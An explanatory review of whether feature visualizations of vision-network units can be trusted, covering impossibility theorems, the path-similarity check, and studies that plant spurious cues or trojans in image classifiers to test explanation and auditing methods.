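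They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation between 0 and 1. An image is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. The visualization consists of four items:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_max is the image that activates the unit most and f_max is its activation, while x_min and f_min are the image and activation at the minimum. People usually have less information than this, since the search may not find the true maximum and viewers often aren't shown the activations or an image for the minimum.

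A decoder is any rule that takes these four items and predicts f(x) for every image x. It could be a computer program, or a person who sees feathers in the visualization and expects photographs of feathers to activate the unit. Geirhos and colleagues judge a decoder by its largest error over all images. They test prediction because researchers use visualizations to understand units, and someone who understands a unit should be able to say something about its response to a new image. They acknowledge that not everyone defines "understanding" this way.

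One decoder ignores the two images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Since f(x) lies between f_min and f_max, this guess is off by at most half the range (Proposition 1). A decoder that uses the images has to do better than this to show that they help predict f(x).

Theorem 1 rules out any guarantee of doing better. Take any decoder D and any function f from one of the classes that the theorem covers. The same class contains a function f′ with the same visualization as f, for which

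max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

The theorem covers unrestricted functions ("black boxes"), neural networks, and neural networks that fit some task perfectly after training. It also covers monotone functions, which only rise or only fall as the inputs increase, and piecewise affine functions, which consist of straight pieces. Theorem 2 concerns the easier question of whether f′(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Unless f is constant, any decoder will get even this wrong for some f′ and some image.

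The theorems don't imply that every decoder fails on every unit. A decoder that always predicts one particular function is right whenever the unit computes that function. But no one can determine from the visualization whether the unit does.

### The proof with numbers

The proof needs only two functions of a single input. Suppose the visualization shows the minimum, 0, at x = 0.2 and the maximum, 1, at x = 0.8. One function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The other starts climbing at x = 0.2 and reaches 1 by x = 0.5.

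| x | 0 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late climber | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Early climber | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have the same visualization, so a decoder must make the same prediction p for both at x = 0.5. Its error is p for the function that climbs late and 1 − p for the one that climbs early. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, which is no better than guessing the midpoint. The same two functions prove Theorem 2, because at x = 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum.

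Both functions are monotone and piecewise affine, and a tiny neural network can compute either of them. The late climber, for example, is

f(x) = [max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.8)] / 0.3

which takes two hidden neurons. To cover trained networks, Geirhos and colleagues invent a task for each function. They draw x at random and label it 1 with probability f(x), and otherwise 0. The best possible predictor of these labels is f itself, so perfect training would produce it. This shows that some task leads to each function, but not that recognizing photographs does.

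The proof assumes that the visualization reports a maximum at 0.8 for both functions, but the late climber is at its maximum everywhere from 0.8 to 1, and the early climber everywhere from 0.5 to 1. If the search always reported the leftmost maximum, it would report 0.8 for the late climber and 0.5 for the early one, and a decoder could tell them apart. Tilting the flat parts slightly removes the ties. For example, both functions can start at 0.01, fall to 0 at x = 0.2, rise to 1 at x = 0.8 and end at 0.99, with the late climber at 0.01 and the early climber at 0.99 when x = 0.5. Each function then has one minimum and one maximum, in the same places as the other's, and the two still differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5. They are no longer monotone, but the same result holds for monotone functions with the minimum at x = 0 and the maximum at x = 1.

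Two functions with the same visualization can also disagree almost completely at almost every input. One could be close to 0 everywhere except for a narrow spike at 0.8, and the other close to 1 everywhere except for a narrow dip at 0.2. Restricting the question to photographs would therefore not be enough to make the decoder work, because the two functions could disagree on the photographs too.

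### What stronger assumptions buy

For a black box, the result is hardly surprising. Geirhos and colleagues remark that one can conclude little about an unconstrained function from the location of its maximum. The theorems are more interesting because they show how much one has to know about a unit before one can conclude more.

| What we know about the unit | What the visualization guarantees |
|---|---|
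| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | No better than the midpoint |
| It is monotone or piecewise affine | No better than the midpoint |
| It is convex | Hardly better than the midpoint |
| Its slope has a known limit | Better, if the limit is low enough |
| It is affine, with several inputs | Usually not enough to recover the function |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Exact prediction |

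Between any two points on its graph, a convex function never rises above the straight line joining them. Suppose the minimum is 0 at 0.2 and the maximum is 1 at 1. The function could follow the straight line between these points, or it could stay at 0 until 0.6 and then climb in a straight line to 1. At 0.6 the two functions have values 0.5 and 0, so a decoder given only the extremes will be off by at least a quarter of the range for one of them. At 0.7 the values are 0.625 and 0.25, so the extremes don't determine whether the function is closer to its maximum or its minimum there.

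Geirhos and colleagues prove a bound of a quarter and leave open whether knowing that a function is convex could halve the error. In the worst case, this knowledge barely reduces the error. If the second function stays at 0 until 0.99, the straight line is at 0.9875 there, so the unavoidable error is half the gap, or more than 0.49.

A limit on the slope can help much more. A function is L-Lipschitz if it never changes by more than L times the distance between two inputs. The late and early climbers both have a slope of about 3.3, so a limit of 4 would exclude neither. With a limit of 2, the function can be no higher than 0.6 at x = 0.5, because it started from 0 at 0.2. It can be no lower than 0.4, because it still has to reach 1 by 0.8. A guess of 0.5 is then off by at most 0.1. In general, knowing L brings no improvement on the midpoint if

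L ≥ 2 (f_max − f_min) / |x_max − x_min|

Adversarial examples suggest that ordinary image classifiers are probably much too steep for the limit to help. Training against such examples tends to make a network less steep, so Geirhos and colleagues also tried to produce misleading visualizations for a ResNet50 trained this way. They altered it so that the units of one layer had nearly identical visualizations, while its accuracy fell only from 63.92 to 63.78 percent. Adversarial training evidently doesn't protect against such tampering. This isn't a direct test of the theorem, though, because the alteration may have made the network steeper again.

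### Cows, grass and affine units

An affine function multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, and two points on the line determine the rest. With more inputs, the minimum and maximum usually don't determine the function.

For example, suppose that a unit's inputs are the amount of cow in a picture, c, and the amount of grass, g, both from 0 to 1. These two units have the same visualization:

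f₁ = 0.9c + 0.1g

f₂ = 0.1c + 0.9g

Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 1 for a cow on grass and their minimum of 0 for a picture with neither. For an empty pasture, the first unit's activation is 0.1 and the second's is 0.9. The visualization shows that the cow and the grass both raise the activation, but not by how much. Someone who sees the cow and concludes that the unit detects cows will be right about the first unit but badly wrong about the second, which responds mostly to grass.

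Geirhos and colleagues prove the affine case with a different pair of functions. Their proof lists a minimum at (0, 0) among the cases in which one can recover the function exactly, but the cow and grass units show that this is a mistake. The theorem still holds, and the visualization leaves more affine functions undetermined than their proof suggests.

This example is closer to real networks than the one-input functions, since the raw score of a last-layer unit is an affine function of the activations in the layer before it. But it also shows how a real visualization could be more informative than the theorem allows. If more cow means less grass because a picture has limited space, so that c + g can't exceed 1, the highest-scoring picture is all cow for the first unit and all grass for the second.

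A prior can have a similar effect. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding regularization, such as a penalty on large pixel values, could make affine units predictable. If the penalty is on the squares of the pixel values, and the best image stays within the limits on those values, that image is proportional to the affine unit's weights. It then shows how strongly each pixel affects the activation as well as whether it raises or lowers it. A known prior makes the picture more informative here, though priors can also mislead by adding content unrelated to the unit.

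### Adding dataset examples

Showing several dataset examples as well as the visualization gives the decoder more points on the function's graph. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the impossibility results extend to this case, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near them. *Randomized versus deterministic optimization for convex and symmetric input classes* (2026) uses the same reasoning in optimization theory. For any n points, a rich enough class of functions contains one that is zero at all of them but not everywhere. Adding such a function to f changes the unit's behavior without changing its activation for any of the n examples.

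Dataset examples also show that every other photograph in the collection activates the unit less. If the top nine have activations between 0.9 and 1, the rest could be anywhere between 0 and 0.9, so knowing this improves the midpoint guess only slightly.

A defender of feature visualization could fairly object to using the theorems to rank methods. The argument applies to any finite set of measurements, including tests with edited photographs, so it gives no special reason to distrust visualizations. But some measurements are better chosen than others. A photograph of an empty pasture would distinguish the cow unit from the grass unit, while a hundred more photographs of cows on grass would not.

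### What passing the path-similarity check adds

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a visualization of a cow on grass could pass the path-similarity check even if the unit responded only to the grass. For example, if an earlier layer contains one unit for cows and another for grass, the affine units f₁ and f₂ combine them differently. The visualization still gets the same score in that layer for both, because the check there doesn't use the weights 0.9 and 0.1.

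Passing the check makes it less likely that the unit reached its maximum through processing that photographs never trigger, which the maximum alone can't show. But a pass is evidence about only one image, so it leaves open how the unit responds to others, such as the empty pasture.

Similar activity in an earlier layer does not guarantee a similar response from the unit. The unit's response is f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the layers up to the earlier one and g is the rest of the network. If the visualization and a photograph produced exactly the same h(x), the unit would respond equally to both. If they produced nearly the same h(x), the responses could differ by up to the slope limit of g times the distance between the two lists of activations. The check measures neither the slope limit nor the distance, and two lists with a perfect Spearman correlation can still be far apart. Running the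 photograph through the network would show how the unit responds to it.

### How far a worst-case proof reaches

The theorems guarantee that some unit would defeat any given decoder, but not that training ever produces such a unit. A person who sees feathers and predicts a response to feathers might be right about nearly every unit in a real network, so the theorems are compatible with experiments in which people predicted responses better than chance. For practical purposes, the more useful quantity would be an average error:

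E_f E_x |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|

Here f is a random unit from the networks that training produces and x is a random photograph. Theorem 1 is compatible with almost any value of this average, from nearly zero to a value worse than the midpoint guess gives. Geirhos and colleagues leave its size as an open problem, because calculating it would require knowing in detail which functions training on realistic data tends to produce.

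They argue that a network could easily learn the counterexamples, because these are simple and belong to large families of similar functions. This is convincing for the late and early climbers, since the late one would not be an odd function for a network to learn. It is less convincing for drastic mismatches. Geirhos and colleagues did produce these in Inception-V1, giving the last-layer units the visualizations of other classes, and this reduced accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. But they had to build the mismatch into the network deliberately.

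Some evidence suggests that a channel's highest activations account for little of its effect in an ordinary trained network. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of ImageNet's validation photographs. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a channel most, or 0.2 percent of the total, accounted for 1.5 percent of its effect. That is over seven times their share of the photographs. The top tenth accounted for 31 percent.

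Sometimes a unit's weaker activations concern a different subject from its strongest ones. One unit near the end of the network responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Another responded to birds throughout, but the kind of bird varied with the activation level. A decoder that extrapolated from the maximum would miss the snow unit's response to dog-like animals, though it would do reasonably well on the bird unit.

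Oikarinen and Weng also compared methods for describing units in words, by testing how well another model could use the descriptions to predict activations for new photographs. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was between 0.09 and 0.19 for three earlier methods, which concentrate on the strongest activations, and 0.38 for their own method, which uses the whole range. The strongest activations therefore carried some information about the rest, but not much. These descriptions came from photographs, and synthetic visualizations might do better or worse.

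*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports similar evidence from an experiment that divided each unit's activations into five bands and blocked one band at a time. Blocking one of the bands changed the network's prediction in 9.7 percent of cases, and blocking any of the other four changed it in 11.6 to 13.8 percent. Blocking only the very highest activations changed it in 12.9 percent. The bands may contain very different numbers of activations, so the figures don't show that a weak activation matters as much as a strong one, but the weaker activations clearly matter in total.

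### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

The theory suggests that visualizations should work better for simpler functions, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1. For each unit, they used a score of how well people could tell from its visualizations which of two photographs activated it more. The scores came from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel's *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023).

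To measure how linear a unit was, they ran activation maximization for 512 steps from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most. If the unit were affine, its gradient would be the same everywhere, and the search would keep moving in the same direction. The more the gradient turns from one step to the next, the less linear the unit is along that path. They averaged the angle between successive gradients over the 20 photographs.

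Units with smaller angles at the beginning of the path tended to be easier for people to interpret (Spearman's r = −.36, p = .001). The correlation weakened as more of the path was included. A global measure, the distance between the path and a straight line from the starting photograph to the final image, had no relation to people's scores (r = .02, p = .86).

Geirhos and colleagues call the result preliminary, and it supports the theory only weakly. A correlation of −.36 accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the rankings, and they examined two measures and many path lengths before arriving at it. The units also came from different layers, so depth could have affected both their linearity and people's scores. The theory's prediction is not very clear either, since an affine unit with several inputs can still be impossible to recover from its maximum and minimum. Training networks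 to be more linear, as Geirhos and colleagues suggest, would be a better test.

### Averages over images

No later work appears to have calculated how often training produces units that defeat a decoder. The closest theoretical result averages over images, not trained networks. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) consider methods that label a unit with a concept, such as "dog", by comparing its activations with the presence of that concept in a sample of images. They ask how much the measured agreement can differ from the true agreement over all images of the same kind.

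If agreement is the share of images on which the unit and the concept are both present or both absent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error for every candidate concept is at most

√( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

where k is the number of concepts and n is the number of images. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.023. The concept with the best measured score is then within about 0.046 of the best true score.

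This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the theorem guarantees agreement only on average. The guarantee also requires that the images be drawn at random, whereas activation maximization picks the most extreme one. A random sample of photographs therefore supports claims about a unit's usual behavior much better than any number of maxima.

However, a poor explanation can score high on accuracy. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a unit was active on 5 percent of images and the concept was present in only 0.1 percent. The explanation was correct for 95 percent of images, mostly because the unit was inactive and the concept was absent, but fewer than 2 percent of the images that activated the unit contained the concept.

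Random sampling also can't distinguish concepts that always occur together. Yan and colleagues describe a unit in a model for chest X-rays that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but really responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If the markings appeared on exactly the X-rays that showed cloudy lungs, both concepts would get the same score however many X-rays the researchers sampled.

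## Experiments with planted or known spurious correlations

Separating the hospital's markings from the cloudy lungs would require an X-ray that had one without the other. The same problem arises for feature visualizations in an example from Geirhos and colleagues, where every cow in the training photographs stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass can then pass the path-similarity check for a unit that responds only to the grass, and the viewer gets no warning.

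The example is hypothetical, but researchers can create real ones by planting a misleading cue in the training data. They then know what the network has learned and can test whether an explanation reveals it.

### Three pictures of a pasture

Suppose that the network has one unit that responds to grass and another that responds to cows. Here are some invented activations, on a scale from 0 to 1:

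| Picture | Grass unit | Cow unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Grass alone | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cow on sand | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The cow on grass activates both units equally, so it could pass for a visualization of either. Removing the cow lowers the cow unit's activation by 0.8 and slightly raises the grass unit's, because more grass is visible. Replacing the grass with sand lowers the grass unit's activation by 0.8 and leaves the cow unit's unchanged. Either change distinguishes the units, but the training set contains no cows on sand, so researchers would have to edit a photograph or take a new one.

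It is also unclear why the grass unit's visualization would contain a cow, since grass alone activates the unit more. A search that only maximized activation should leave the cow out, which is what Olah and colleagues meant when they claimed that optimization separates causes from correlates. Geirhos and colleagues do not say where the cow comes from, but the most likely source is whatever makes the picture realistic. The method might start from a photograph of a cow, or it might use a generator that has learned to put cows in pastures. Such methods are also the most likely to do well on the path-similarity check. The standard recipe has no such source, but its images scored near 0 in most layers of Inception-V1, so they were unlikely to pass falsely.

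### When the accurate picture scores lower

The check can even favour the misleading picture. In the invented example from earlier, the correlation was 0.40 between two photographs of cows and 0.20 between a photograph of a cow and one of an airplane. The difference of 0.20 comes from whatever the cow photographs have in common. We can suppose that half of it comes from the cows and half from the grass.

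| Picture | Correlation with photographs of cows | Path-similarity score | Grass unit's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.40 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Grass alone | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cow on sand | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The image of grass alone accurately shows what the grass unit responds to, but it scores half as high as the cow on grass and the same as the cow on sand, which hardly activates the unit. This is because the score measures resemblance to photographs labeled "cow" and does not take the unit's response into account.

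Geirhos and colleagues call their check a necessary condition for a reliable visualization, but a researcher who required a score of 0.8 would reject the picture of grass and accept the cow on grass. The check is necessary for an image meant to show how the network processes typical photographs of a class, but it does not seem strictly necessary for one meant to show what a unit responds to.

This does little to defend the standard visualizations of Inception-V1. A network can learn to rely on grass only if grass is common in the photographs of cows, and then a picture of grass should score well above 0. The check also has no official pass mark, so 0.5 need not count as a failure. Researchers could reduce the problem by selecting comparison photographs by activation instead of by label. The photographs that most activate the grass unit might include golf courses and empty fields, which a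 picture of grass would closely resemble. But if nearly all the grass in the collection had cows on it, a picture of a cow on grass would again score higher than a picture of grass alone.

In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues recognize a similar conflict in their own method. They write that exposing spurious features may require images that depart from the original photograph, but their penalty discourages such departures.

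Relevance weighting is a partial remedy. Görgün and colleagues use it in VITAL to keep irrelevant backgrounds out of the pictures of hidden units, and it should likewise remove the cow from the grass unit's picture. This works only if the earlier channels respond to cows and grass separately, because the method can't divide a channel that responds to the combination. It also depends on accurate relevance scores. Görgün and colleagues say that any attribution method could in principle supply them, and as an alternative they tried Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original randomization test.

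### Dumbbells with arms attached

The best-known case of feature visualization exposing a spurious correlation comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). When they visualized the class "dumbbell" in one of their networks, the pictures showed dumbbells with a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualization could help to correct such mistakes in training.

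The arms are good evidence about the network because they could not have come from the search's starting point, which was noise, or from its prior, which only required neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

Still, to recognize the arm as spurious, the viewers had to know that the unit's label was "dumbbell" and that an arm is not part of a dumbbell. If they had found the same picture for an unlabeled hidden unit, they might reasonably have concluded that it detected weightlifting, with nothing spurious about it. They also had to find the arm odd, and a disembodied arm is easier to notice than grass under a cow, which looks like ordinary scenery.

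The picture also corresponds only to the first row of the pasture table. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report the network's response to a dumbbell on the floor or to an arm without a dumbbell. Without those results, we can't tell whether the arm was essential to the classification or raised the score only a little.

*UNBOX* (2026) describes a more recent search of this kind. It adjusts the words in an image generator's prompt so that the resulting images raise the probability of a class, using only the classifier's output. The images and words suggest that classifiers, especially vision transformers, rely on backgrounds, accompanying objects and simple geometric patterns. The evidence consists of selected examples, none with a planted cause. A background in one of these images could also come from the generator, unlike the arms in the 2015 images.

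### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 study of randomization tests, later led a study that planted spurious correlations. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital prints on its images. The researchers wanted to know whether explanations would alert her.

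The experiments used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The training images of a single class carried one of three added signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag went on the images of children who had not reached puberty. To confirm that a network had learned to use the signal, the experimenters added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured the share that it now assigned to the class with the planted signal. This directly tests whether the signal causes the network's classification. They called a network "spurious" if this share was above 85 percent, and "normal" if it stayed below 10 percent for every signal and class.

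The study tested four kinds of saliency map and two other explanation methods, but no feature visualizations. The table gives results for hand X-rays and the hospital tag. Each score is the structural similarity between two maps, and the paper treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
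| Spurious network, tagged X-ray; ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged X-ray; ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks, untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who suspected the tag could produce maps for tagged X-rays, and these would highlight it fairly well. But the maps also highlighted the tag when the network did not use it. With the photographs of dogs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it. Guided Backpropagation looks best in the first row, but it gave the most false alarms on the hand X-rays, perhaps because it outlines everything, including printed letters.

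The last row concerns an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and happens to examine X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. The scores clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly differed between the networks. The other methods' maps were only weakly similar, but the table does not show how similar the maps of two normal networks would be, and Binder and colleagues pointed out that noise alone can produce a low similarity score. The better reason to accept the conclusion is that an X-ray without a tag has no tag for a heatmap to highlight. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

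The other two methods had similar limits. TCAV measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user specifies with examples. When the researchers included the spurious signals among the concepts, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they included only medically relevant concepts, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. The remaining method, which ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, was informative only if the user chose an image containing the signal.

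*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates why the choice of image matters. It trained a network to tell sheep from cows and planted a red patch in the training photographs. The network misclassified a sheep in a photograph without the patch. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not explain the error. Tracing the error to the most influential training image, and to the most influential pixels in that image, revealed the patch. Feature visualization might have a similar advantage over saliency maps, because a search that starts from noise can produce a patch even if no test image contains one.

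### People who were told and people who were not

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each participant rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The researchers told one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

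| Explanation | Normal, not told | Spurious, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and knew about the possible signals tended to reject the spurious classifier. Without the warning, no explanation led participants to reject it conclusively. But SmoothGrad and TCAV did lower its median rating to 3, compared with the 4 that participants without an explanation gave both classifiers. The explanations seem to have made some people uneasy without showing them what was wrong, which would be useful if it prompted them to investigate. The influential images lowered the normal classifier's rating just as much, so a lower rating didn't help distinguish the two classifiers.

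Participants' prior knowledge can also distort such a study. *Sparks of Explainability* describes an experiment with a classifier trained on biased photographs of huskies and wolves. Participants can recognize the animals themselves, so they could predict most of an accurate classifier's outputs without understanding how it works. The researchers therefore showed equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications, so that recognizing the animal was not enough to predict the output.

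### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) centers on the missing comparison between normal networks. They trained 12 ResNet-50 classifiers that differed only in their random starting points, and compared them with 24 abnormal ones. Four of the abnormal networks were trained on sets of photographs in which 10, 30, 50 or 100 percent had the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Six others had a backdoor, a small pattern of pixels that makes the network give a wrong answer chosen in advance.

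This study did test a form of feature visualization, called a caricature. It starts from a photograph x and searches for an image x′ that produces a similar but exaggerated response in a layer:

x* = arg max over x′ of ⟨ h(x′), h(x) ⟩

Here h gives the list of activations in the layer, and the brackets denote the dot product of the two lists. A caricature therefore depicts a whole layer's response to one photograph, whereas an ordinary feature visualization depicts a single unit.

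For each photograph, Denain and Steinhardt measured how far the network's picture was from those of the 12 normal networks, and divided this by the average distance among the normal pictures to get a score. They measured distance with LPIPS, which approximates how different two images look to people. The method "detected" a network if the network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network. The table gives the number detected among the networks with less obvious faults.

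| Method | Backdoor (6) | Printed class number (4) | Trained on blurred faces (1) | Trained without one class (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures were the best method for backdoors but tied for the worst for printed numbers, which are the closest thing here to a spurious correlation like grass in photos of cows. The result for printed numbers was the same with two other versions of the distance measure. A visualization method can evidently reveal one kind of hidden cause and almost nothing about another, so success with backdoors is poor evidence that it would reveal a spurious correlation.

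Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the pictures looked more abnormal for photographs that contained the cue. They took 40 photographs with the cue and 40 without, and calculated the probability that a random photograph with it had a higher abnormality score than a random one without it. Chance is 0.5, and with this many photographs, values from 0.4 to 0.6 are indistinguishable from it. They made caricatures in seven layers of each of the four networks trained on photographs with printed numbers. Of the 28 results, 25 were in that range and only one was above 0.7. Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 for the three networks trained with the number on some of their photographs, but only 0.42 for the one trained with it on all of them.

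No people took part, so a high score means that a picture differed from the normal ones, not that anyone would have recognized a printed number in it. The measure also used a dozen normal networks trained in the same way, which an auditor would seldom have. Denain and Steinhardt designed the tests to be easy. Half of their backdoored networks, for example, had the trigger in 30 to 50 percent of the training data. They warn against drawing strong conclusions when a method passes and regard the failures as much stronger evidence.

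The failures do not directly show that ordinary feature visualizations would fail too. A caricature is made to reproduce the response to a photograph, and the 50 photographs in the detection test had no printed numbers. A visualization of a class unit is not based on a photograph and could in principle show the number for its class. Denain and Steinhardt left such methods for future work.

### Forks, cicadas and other planted triggers

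Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested visualizations of class units. They planted 12 triggers, known as trojans, in one ResNet-50, each of which made the network report a particular wrong class:

| Kind of trigger | Example | Share of images on which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji → bullfrog | 92–98% |
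| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar pattern → vizsla (a dog) | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the image | Fork → cicada | 31–43% |

For the natural objects, Casper and colleagues only changed labels. For example, about one training photograph in 1,500 contained a fork, and they relabeled these as "cicada". This is the closest of the three to an ordinary spurious correlation, and they compare it to how any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food.

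They made images for each trigger with nine methods and kept the ten best images per method. Four of the methods were forms of feature visualization. These visualized either the class unit or ten hidden units that strongly influenced it, using either the standard Fourier parameterization or a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The other five were mostly methods for attacking classifiers, such as searching for a patch that makes the network misclassify any picture it is pasted into.

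A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups saw images from one method each, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. When the trigger was a fork, they only had to notice that the images looked more like a fork than like the other seven options, without having to suspect that anything was wrong or think of a fork themselves.

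Even so, no method reached 50 percent on average. The standard Fourier visualizations were among the worst and showed no convincing sign of success for either the class unit or the hidden units. Visualizing the class unit with the small network was among the four best methods, so the failure was not common to all activation maximization, and the choice of parameterization mattered a great deal. No method helped people identify the styles. People did best overall when they saw the images from all nine methods, but the lead was not statistically significant.

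Casper and colleagues gave saliency methods an easier task, since the images already contained the trigger. They compared 16 methods by how well the maps matched the location of a pasted patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, the same kind of program whose output had looked like a plausible explanation in the 2018 study.

Casper and colleagues warn that finding trojans may be much easier than finding real faults, since networks tend to learn planted triggers as unusually strong associations. A fork is also easier to notice than grass, because forks don't normally appear in pictures of cicadas. But the fork is harder to find in another way, because many of the photographs labeled "cicada" showed a real cicada and no fork, while every photograph labeled "cow" contains grass. A search for the strongest activation might therefore produce a cicada without the fork, but it would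 be more likely to include the grass.

### A competition to recover the triggers

The network also contained four secret triggers, and a competition the next year invited researchers to find them. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that the best of the original nine methods had helped people to identify 49 percent of the known triggers, and that one of the entries set a new record. The secret triggers were all natural objects:

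| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| TextCAVs | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| FEUD | Found | Missed | Found | Found |
| Prototype Generation | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| SNAFUE | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Prototype Generation is the most relevant entry here, because Tagade and Rumbelow designed it to produce images that follow natural paths through the network. It is a form of activation maximization with very weak priors. They found that maximizing the class score tended to hide the triggers behind the class's stronger features, so they changed the objective and added a term that rewards variety. The tendency remained, and they doubt that the method is practical for finding trojans at scale. It did find three of the four secret triggers,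 so a method that favors natural paths can still reveal rare causes. But an image of the class's typical features can be faithful to the unit and still omit the feature an auditor needs to see.

The more successful entries looked specifically for anomalies. RFLA-Gen2 and FEUD discouraged images that resembled the target class. RFLA-Gen2 also used differences between the predictions of the altered network and a normal one. TextCAVs listed the concepts to which the altered network was more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet classifier was. The entrants knew that the network had a planted trigger for "drum" and that the trigger was a natural object, but not that it was a carrot. An auditor of an ordinary network would not know which class to suspect, and may have no clean copy for comparison.

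These strategies would also be less suited to finding a spurious correlation. Two networks trained on the same photographs of cows would probably both learn to use the grass, so comparing them would reveal nothing unusual. The competition report describes trojan benchmarks as a "basic sanity check" and acknowledges that not all real faults resemble trojans. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers a large trojan-detection research programme, includes FEUD and its results on the same 16 triggers but does not change these conclusions.

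### Searching for cues without knowing them

Since 2025, several studies have tried to find spurious cues automatically instead of relying on someone to notice them in a picture. Most look for directions in a network's activations that correspond to concepts, and measure how much each direction contributes to a class. They test these concept-based explanations, not images made by activation maximization.

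*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studied seven ImageNet classes in which earlier work had found spurious features, such as graffiti for "freight car". The researchers took one image per class, identified the spurious feature among the most important ones, and switched it off. They then tested the network on images with the spurious feature but without the object, and on images of the object. Switching off the feature reduced the network's reliance on it with little loss of accuracy. Graffiti without a freight car plays the same role as grass without a cow, so this is good evidence that the feature was a real cause. But the researchers already knew which spurious feature to look for in each class.

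*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) does without that knowledge. It defines a spurious feature as one that a network relies on for a class although the two rarely occur together in unbiased data. A program can then search for features with a strong connection to a class and a low rate of co-occurrence, and the paper gives examples for "freight car" and "hummingbird". The definition depends heavily on the data being unbiased. If the cows in the reference photographs also stood on grass, the program would not flag the grass.

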